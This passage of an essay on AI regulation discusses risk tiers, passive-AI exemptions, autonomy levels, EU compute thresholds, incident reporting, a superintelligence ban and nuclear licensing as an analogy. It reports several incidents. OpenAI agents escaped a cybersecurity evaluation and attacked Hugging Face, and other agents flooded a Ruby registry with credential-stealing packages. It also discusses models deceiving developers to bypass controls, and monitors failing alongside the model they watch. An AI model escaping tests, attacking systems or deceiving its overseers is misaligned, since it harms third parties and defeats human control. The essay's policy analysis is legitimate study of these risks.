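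| RT-3 | Strong on all three axes | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk and meets requirements for cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

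The requirements are much stricter for RT-3 than for RT-2, and which tier a language model falls into can depend entirely on its autonomy. Aguirre lists o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, as strong in intelligence, and it also meets his definition of strong generality. If o3 is not autonomous, it falls into RT-2, and OpenAI could have released it after registration, audits and an approved safety case. If it is autonomous, it falls into RT-3, and OpenAI would have had to guarantee its safety, which no developer could do for such a model in 2025.

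Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone can "easily" make autonomous, and his survey of AI abilities notes that software wrapped around a language model can turn it into an agent. Yet he lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, perhaps because early agents built on it failed so often. Two officials applying these tiers in March 2025 could therefore have reached opposite decisions about every leading model.

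### A question-answering model that starts paying bills

Suppose a company trains a general question-answering model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model performs at expert level in law and accounting. Its training compute exceeds the limit for the first exemption, which is 10^26 FLOP or lower, and the model is neither weak nor narrow. The company claims that the model is passive because it only writes text for people to read. An auditor agrees, and the company also meets the requirements of RT-2.

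An accountancy firm buys access to an AI model, and for a year its staff type in questions and read the answers. Then an employee writes a short program that passes each incoming email to the model, sends the replies it drafts and makes the payments it recommends. A criminal emails a forged invoice, and the system pays £40,000 out of a client's account.

The accountancy firm now operates a general, capable and autonomous system. Strict liability covers operators as well as creators, so the client can recover the money from the firm without proving fault. The client can do the same with the developer only if the employee's program was a modest modification, because in that case the model was never passive and the auditor should have refused the exemption. Otherwise, the developer keeps the exemption however many customers write the same program.

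The tiers have a timing problem. Once the model can send email and make payments, it is strong on all three axes and belongs in RT-3, which requires an authority to approve the safety plan before training. But by then the developer has already finished training. The rule can work only if the authority classifies a model by what customers could build with it, before there is a model to test.

### What an auditor would have to find out

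An auditor cannot apply the word "modest" without a limit on the time, money, data and skill a modifier may use. A legislature or an agency has to choose that limit, because no experiment can determine it. Recent results suggest the limit would have to be very low for many capable models to qualify as passive.

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 114 simulated customer-service tasks, in which it had to find and fix faults on a customer's phone or account. It solved 31 tasks at first, and 100 after they trained it on 207 conversations from a stronger model. The training took less than four and a half hours on one graphics processor and adjusted a number of parameters equal to 0.4% of the model's total. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78 training examples, though these were long examples of software and research work.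 The resulting model scored 73.5% on a test of agent tasks, against 45.1% for GLM-4.5, a leading open model. The customer-service model could already use tools before the extra training, so that result shows that someone can improve an existing agent with little data and computing, but not that the same method would work on a model that had only ever answered questions.

Vatsa and Eiers also got good results without changing the model. They used a separate program that tracked the facts of each case, chose the next step and sent standard messages. The program solved 79% of the tasks with no language model. When it could pass the remaining turns to the unmodified Qwen, about 1.5 times per conversation, they solved 109 of 114 tasks together. Aguirre suggests that developers might keep a general model from becoming autonomous by limiting its ability to plan. But in a routine like this, ordinary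 code can do the planning, and a test of the model's own planning would not detect this. The method helped little with software repairs, where most of the work is writing rather than choosing the next step.

An auditor could run such trials within whatever limit the law set. One success would refute the developer's claim, but failures would prove much less, because a customer might find a better method. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep trying, so in practice the exemption for passive AI would favour companies that keep their models on their own machines.

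The auditor would also have to know what customers connect to the model and whether anyone supervises the result. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the software that runs it, its tools and its environment. A developer sees only part of this. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link a business customer's separate requests into one session, or tell whether the financial trades that its model orders are actually carried out.

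Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but the accountancy firm's system would take such actions all day. Anthropic concludes that tests before deployment cannot fully capture an agent's autonomy, because the model, the user and the product all shape it. Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in sharing responsibility with its customers, but the accountancy case supports its conclusion.

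One existing method would help once the payment program exists. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent by inspecting the code that runs it, which avoids the cost and danger of letting it act. An inspector who read the employee's program would see that it pays bills without asking anyone, but the auditor who approved the model a year earlier had no such program to read.

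### Levels of autonomy

Regulators could instead classify the finished product by how much it involves its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels. At level 1 the user makes the plans and asks the agent for help. At level 2 the user and the agent share the work. At level 3 the agent takes the lead but consults the user about preferences and direction. At level 4 it asks the user only for approval or for help with an obstacle. At level 5 the user can only watch the agent and switch it off.

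The accountancy firm could move from level 1 to level 5 without any change to the model. Answering staff questions is level 1. A program that prepares payments for a partner to approve is at level 4, and the employee's program is at level 5. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the model's capability. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run with particular tools in a particular environment. Changing the tools could invalidate the certificate, so the firm would need a new one before it connected the agent to payments.

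This would spare the auditor from guessing what counts as a modest modification. But the authority would have to find out that an employee at a small firm had written a program. Many current products also have no single level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 agents. One chat window could provide both passive answers at level 1 and actions on the web at level 4. Business platforms were at levels 1 to 2 while a customer designed an agent, and often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running, when a new email might trigger it. Only four of the 30 products had safety reports about the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

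An agent's autonomy level is also a poor measure of danger. An agent that can only do sums is harmless, even if it works without supervision at level 5. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an agent that needs one simple approval before it acts may be about as risky as one that needs none. People also tire of approving actions. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so Anthropic thinks they had switched to a different kind of supervision. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action.

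Nobody has yet shown how to measure the levels reliably. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding help each round until it succeeds often enough. The less help it needs, the higher its level. But an agent that never asks permission and often fails might need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low level even though nothing stops it from acting alone.

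### Who has to prove what

Aguirre's plan works better than a law that requires one design when regulators don't know which designs are safer. Strict liability applies unless the developer proves that its model qualifies for lighter rules, so a regulator who can't tell whether a model is passive can refuse the exemption. The developer may still sell the model, and it pays more only if the model does harm. The developer also knows the model better than any official does, and the chance of an exemption gives it a reason to learn more.

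Aguirre also argues, in *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on tools, that waiting has an advantage over rushing. People who delay a useful technology can still have it later, but they may never recover from a catastrophe. Let p be the probability that a developer's claim is true, A the cost of a wrong approval and R the cost of a wrong refusal. Approval is the better choice only if

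p > A / (A + R).

If a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the auditor has to be more than 90% sure that approval is correct before granting it. The ratio depends on the effects of a refusal. Losing an exemption from strict liability may do a developer little harm, whereas a refusal under the tiers could keep a good AI medical adviser away from patients.

Auditors would struggle to reach 90%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 developers claim their models are passive and 20 are right. The auditors catch 80% of the false claims and wrongly reject 10% of the true ones. They approve 18 true claims and 16 false ones, so an approved model has only a 53% chance of being passive. To raise that to 90%, they would have to catch 78 of the 80 false claims.

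Accreditation doesn't give auditors knowledge that regulators lack, because both rely on the same immature tests. Careful auditors would refuse to certify almost every large general model, so the plan would impose strict liability on almost all of them and give little advantage to any design. That may be a good law, but it would not steer developers towards passive AI. If developers could choose a lenient auditor, the exemption would go to whoever wrote the most persuasive safety case.

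Companies could also relabel their models to fit the definitions. Because "weak" refers to a model's intended tasks, a company could declare a purpose for which its model is mediocre and not mention what else it does well. "Narrow" is harder to abuse because the developer must have trained the model for its limited tasks, which excludes a general chatbot sold as a tax adviser. A developer might claim a guarantee based on proofs that cover only the surrounding software. Aguirre leaves the definitions to groups of companies working with nonprofits and government agencies, so firms that want the exemptions would help write the definitions.

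The exemption for small models is the easiest to check, but its limits may become too loose as training becomes more efficient. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 6.4 × 10^25 in three years and could qualify for the exemption. He expects that governments may have to lower the limits.

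Strict liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a firm worth £10 billion causes £1 trillion of damage, its victims recover at most 1% of their losses. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large disasters, but he wants it in force quickly, while governments build the agencies that would run the tiers.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A year later the Future of Life Institute backed a much simpler design rule. It announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes the declaration's supporters as faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. By December, the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 313 organisations and 908 individual signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

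The original text, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dates from a January meeting in New Orleans. Under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", it opposes AI systems "designed so that they can" copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", prevent people from switching them off or control weapons of mass destruction. It also calls for independent review, before development, of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. It has no tiers and no exemption for passive AI. Its signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the principles, so signing does not commit them to a particular legal definition.

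To enforce the clause, a regulator would need to decide what "designed so that they can" means, but would not need to rank passive, readable and provable designs. If the phrase refers to the developer's purpose, inspectors can look for evidence in plans and code, but they will miss abilities that nobody intended. If it refers to what the system is able to do, the clause covers much more. For example, an agent with command-line access to the computer that stores its weights can copy them, and a customer may have given it that access.

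"Autonomously self-improve" has no clear starting point either. In Aguirre's account of how AI speeds up its own development, AI systems first help human researchers, then generate training data and write their own supporting software, and finally improve themselves without people. Each stage removes some human work, so lawmakers would have to decide where autonomy begins.

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (July 2026) sets a narrower limit. It opposes fully automated, repeated self-improvement only where there is no way to monitor the system and, if necessary, halt it. An inspector could test the ability to halt the system by ordering a halt and timing it, though a system that stops during a drill might not stop when it could gain by continuing.

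## Rules that do not rank designs

Aguirre's exemptions and the Pro-Human Declaration would require officials to decide what kind of system a developer has built. Some lawmakers have tried to avoid that decision by regulating any model that is large, capable or risky enough, whatever its design, and letting the developer work out how to make it safe. Officials then don't have to know whether passive models are safer than agents, but they need a way to measure size, capability or risk.

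### Europe's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that harm from the model could spread on a large scale. The stricter rules apply by default to any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can estimate this figure before training begins. For the usual kind of language model, training takes roughly

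6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the developer doubles either number, the model needs 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses it. An official can check this sum without knowing anything about what the model will do.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, however. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts this criticism but defends computing-power thresholds for rules that mainly require paperwork. It argues that there may be no other workable measure until governments can evaluate models well themselves, and that the worst result of a mistake is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. This defence is much weaker for rules that forbid something.

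The threshold also affects some designs more than others. OpenAI's sparse, readable models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. An ordinary model trained with 10^23 FLOP is far below the European threshold, but a sparse model of the same ability would need 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The sparse model's developer could face the strictest rules because it chose a design that is easier to inspect.

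The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, such as the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, the number of users, and test results, including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Considering autonomy and tools is the closest the regime comes to judging a design. But the annex sets no scale for autonomy, and a model the Commission designates for this reason takes on only the duties that very large models already have.

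A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. A company with a passive model could make this argument. The Commission would then have to judge the model's design, but only for that one model and with evidence supplied by the developer.

### What European developers have to do

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

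Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply. Signatories have to consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on the model's capabilities. They must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release the model, and explain the decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

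The Code's examples of safeguards include methods for making a model's written reasoning more transparent, techniques that give high-confidence numerical guarantees about its behaviour, filtering what users type and training the model to refuse requests. Developers choose what suits their models, so a signatory doesn't have to make its model interpretable, keep it passive or prove anything about it. If researchers find a better method, developers can adopt it without waiting for the Code to be amended.

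Officials still have to judge whether a developer's assessment is good, which is hard when the developer also wrote the standard. Suppose one company sets its limit for biological risk at "gives a novice noticeable help", and another at "guides a novice through making a known pathogen from start to finish". The same model could exceed the first limit but not the second. The AI Office wouldn't have to rank designs, but to object to a company's limit it would need its own view of how much help is too much and a test that measures it.

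The Code and the Commission's guidelines also aren't binding. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* calls them the most authoritative reading of the Act short of a court ruling, and notes that the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

### When a break-in counts as an incident

A regulator who doesn't judge designs in advance depends heavily on learning what goes wrong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents were involved, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the Act clearly required it to.

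The Act's definition of a serious incident comes from its rules for finished products. It covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only property seems relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, and lawyers usually take that to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, though a court could disagree.

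The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale during the incident, which gave Europe a stronger claim to a report. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

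California's law has similar gaps. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. When a model deceives them to get around their controls, they must report it only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders can't tell whether the model mainly responsible for the July attack was that large. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will probably overtake today's best.

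LawAI's remedy is to make developers report observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or attacking another computer, even if no one is hurt. The duty would cover all of a large developer's models, including those still in training. This is a good way to regulate when theory is weak, because an official can confirm that an agent left its test environment without being able to explain why. A few years of such reports might also show which designs do it most often.

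### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much harsher rule that also applies regardless of design. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding people's across a broad range of tasks. The definition also includes any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

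The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had working rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor models throughout their development and use, and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

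This definition treats tools and agents alike. If LawZero built a Predictor that answered most questions better than people could, the ban would cover it even if it had no goals. People who think passive superintelligence would be safe will see this as a serious drawback, while those who expect customers to quickly turn any such system into an agent will see it as the bill's main strength.

Officials would have to choose which people to compare a system with, because the summary doesn't specify this. A model might beat a typical adult at 90 of 100 tasks but the best specialists at only 40. It would then count as superintelligent if the standard were typical adults, but fall well short if it were specialists. Using typical adults as the standard, the ban might cover models already on sale. The word "easily" causes the same problem as Aguirre's "modest modification".

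The ability to disempower humanity would be even harder to measure, because nobody can run the full test. An agency could check whether a model can break into computers, copy itself or persuade strangers to help it, but it would have to guess how these abilities would combine against a government that fought back. It is also hard to verify that a dangerous capability has been removed, because training a model to forget something may only hide it. A bill that does not rank designs would therefore still require regulators to have some of the same knowledge about what happens inside a model.

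### Perplexity as a limit

In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had a shared set of safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

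Such standards could include a limit that rises over time, with each lab having to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed the next step. One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i.

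If a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of those probabilities is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It is inexpensive to test, and it keeps improving after models reach full marks on ordinary exams. Researchers can also forecast it fairly well from the size of a planned training run, so a lab could know in advance that it was about to cross a limit. They have had much less success forecasting what a model with a given perplexity will be able to do, or what harm it could cause. Human ability is also hard to place on the scale, because even small language models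 predict the next token better than people do.

Perplexity also does not measure much of what makes agents capable. Rewarding a model for completing tasks can greatly change how it handles a long job without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities when working unsupervised.

A lab could cheat by altering its model to give half of all probability, at every step, to a nonsense token that never appears in any text. This would halve the probability of each real token and double the perplexity from 4 to 8. Anyone could recover the original model by telling the software to ignore the nonsense token. An inspector would soon notice this crude trick, but subtler methods exist, such as leaving out training data that resembles the test.

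Even honest labs would need to agree on units, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7. Regulators could solve this by measuring prediction error per character.

A limit on perplexity could also influence which designs labs choose. Labs that are not allowed to improve their models' predictions can still make better products by training models with rewards for results. Bengio wants to exclude this kind of training because it may give models goals. The limit would therefore favour agents over predictors, even though it doesn't mention design. Perplexity might work better as a signal that a model needs closer examination, which is how Europe uses computing power, than as a measure of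 how dangerous the model is.

### How nuclear regulators moved beyond one design

American nuclear regulators have had far longer to look for a measure of risk that works for every design. The Atomic Energy Commission issued Part 50, the basic rules for licensing reactors, in 1956. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explained in a March announcement that these rules were built around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Developers of other reactors had to ask for exemptions from requirements that didn't fit their designs. NRC (2026) describes the new Part 53, which any type of reactor can use, as the first major update to the licensing standards since 1956.

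In 2019, Congress asked for a framework open to all reactor technologies. The final rule took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC 2026). It is optional, so developers can still apply under the older rules. Each applicant has to show that its own plant is safe enough. When someone complained that the draft didn't explain how to tell whether one reactor was safer than another, NRC (2026) replied that its requirements were "not intended to establish reactor safety by comparison".

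The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) starts with a limit on radiation dose. In the accidents that engineers use to design the plant's main safety equipment, a person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. Rem measures the effect of radiation on the body, so the same limit applies whether water, gas or molten salt cools the reactor. Applicants can support their claims with analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these.

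People who commented on the draft still disputed the 25 rem figure, and some wanted 10 or 5 rem instead, partly to protect pregnant women and children. The NRC answered that 25 rem is a reference value for designing equipment, not an acceptable dose, and that it relies on all its requirements together to assure safety.

For other accidents, including very rare ones, applicants must estimate the total risk and compare it with a target that the NRC accepts. NRC staff proposed targets for Part 53 based on goals that the agency adopted in 1986. The risk of early death from an accident would be at most 5 in 10 million a year for people living within a mile of a plant, and the risk of fatal cancer would be at most 2 in a million a year for people within ten miles. The commissioners refused in March 2024 to write these figures into the rule, but applicants may still use them or propose their own.

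Some older targets do depend on the design. In 1990 the NRC adopted a goal for new reactors of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to the core, and less than one in a million of a large release of radioactive material. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the core-damage goal would be expected to have one such accident in a century. The agency concedes that "core damage" may have no meaningful definition for a molten salt reactor, where the fuel may already be liquid.

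Even with this experience, the new system is unfinished. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) argued that a single measure of total risk could make possible a complete framework for all designs. One commenter on the draft rule objected that such measures had taken years to develop and that it was unrealistic to expect an applicant to invent one for a single application. The NRC published its draft advice on acceptable measures, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), only in August of that year, and took comments until 21 September. It is also proposing further changes to licensing, oversight and siting as part of what it calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

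### Why AI has no such figures

An invented example shows how a nuclear risk figure is calculated. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when operators need it, and a backup fails equally often. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in 10 million years. Now suppose that a single fault, such as a flood, disables both cooling systems one time in 1,000. The accident then becomes about 11 times as likely, roughly once in 900,000 years.

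Engineers can estimate such numbers because pumps and pipes have long service records and physics limits how they can fail. One commenter on Part 53 still called the lowest frequencies unverifiable, which is fair, because plants have not run long enough to test an estimate of once in a million years. But other engineers can dispute and improve every step in the calculation.

An AI regulator can carry out hardly any of these steps. Nobody has a catalogue of the events that lead a model to cause a disaster, or reliable failure rates for its safeguards. Developers also replace their models within months, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one. Failures are rarely independent. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the same prompt may make both fail, much as one flood can disable two pumps.

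AI also lacks a common unit of harm. A reactor's main danger is the release of radioactive material, so a dose in rem covers most of the harm that people nearby fear. A general-purpose model might help a fraudster, leak medical records or escape its developer's control, and nobody has a scale for combining these harms. Regulators could set a separate limit for each, as the European Code encourages, but they would need a way to estimate each harm.

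Deliberate attacks make the comparison even less favourable. Part 53 doesn't require plants to have special protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, and the NRC covers other kinds of sabotage in separate security rules. Misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, so a useful estimate would have to include it. But an attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it, so a failure that happened once in a million random trials may then happen every day.

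AI regulators could still borrow the NRC's way of dealing with uncertainty. For accidents outside the basic design cases, a plant's safety analysis must not rely exclusively on a single piece of engineering, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust". A similar rule for AI would let a developer present a proof, a reading of the model's internal activity or a promise that the model is passive, but never as the only reason to believe the model is safe. Officials wouldn't have to rank the three, but they would have to check that the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason. This is difficult, but easier than estimating the total risk.

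### Whether to build capacity first

If regulators can't yet measure the dangers, one option is to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on being able to write good ones later, as *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes. Governments would hire experts, obtain information from developers, and give agencies flexible powers to use if a serious danger became clear.

Winter and Bullock's case rests on four assumptions. AI might transform society within ten years as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait for the technology to arrive before they start. Given the stakes, Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance that the money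 spent on a measure is wasted.

They doubt that governments can write detailed rules for a technology before understanding it. Congress tried in 1992 with a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Rules also tend to last, and developers were still asking for exemptions from Part 50's assumptions about water-cooled reactors 70 years later. But Part 50 also shows that a rule written around one design can serve that design for decades, so early rules aren't always wasted.

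Casper and colleagues worry more about waiting. They argue that the evidence governments are waiting for is incomplete in predictable ways, partly because companies control much of it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Harms that are hard to measure also get less attention, and there is no data on a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and nine successes alone are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 28%.

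Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used calls for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. This history gives governments a reason to collect evidence themselves. It doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is acting in bad faith, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating such people as a single group.

They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. They argue that a lack of knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to pass process rules at once, because process rules produce that knowledge. They list 15 such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A requirement to build only readable or passive models also governs how developers work,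 but it could cost them far more than keeping records, so the argument for acting early doesn't apply to it.

The two papers therefore agree on much of what governments should do now. Winter and Bullock want better information, and they cite the transparency laws in California and New York as proof that moderate measures can pass. Casper and colleagues don't ask for immediate bans. The papers disagree about how much delay is safe. Winter and Bullock's plan depends on governments recognising when to stop waiting, and if Collingridge is right, governments may recognise this only when strict rules have become expensive.

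Governments have almost no means of slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow it if that ever became necessary. Better information would be of limited use to a government that decided to slow development but had no way to do it.

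Governments could reduce the danger of waiting too long by deciding in advance which events would trigger stricter rules. Companies would then find it harder to respond to each new incident by asking for more research, and governments wouldn't have to restrict anything until an event on the list occurred. The list would have to name events officials can observe, and it could easily omit the one that matters. For example, California's lawmakers defined a loss-of-control incident before July 2026, and their definition left out break-ins that injure nobody.
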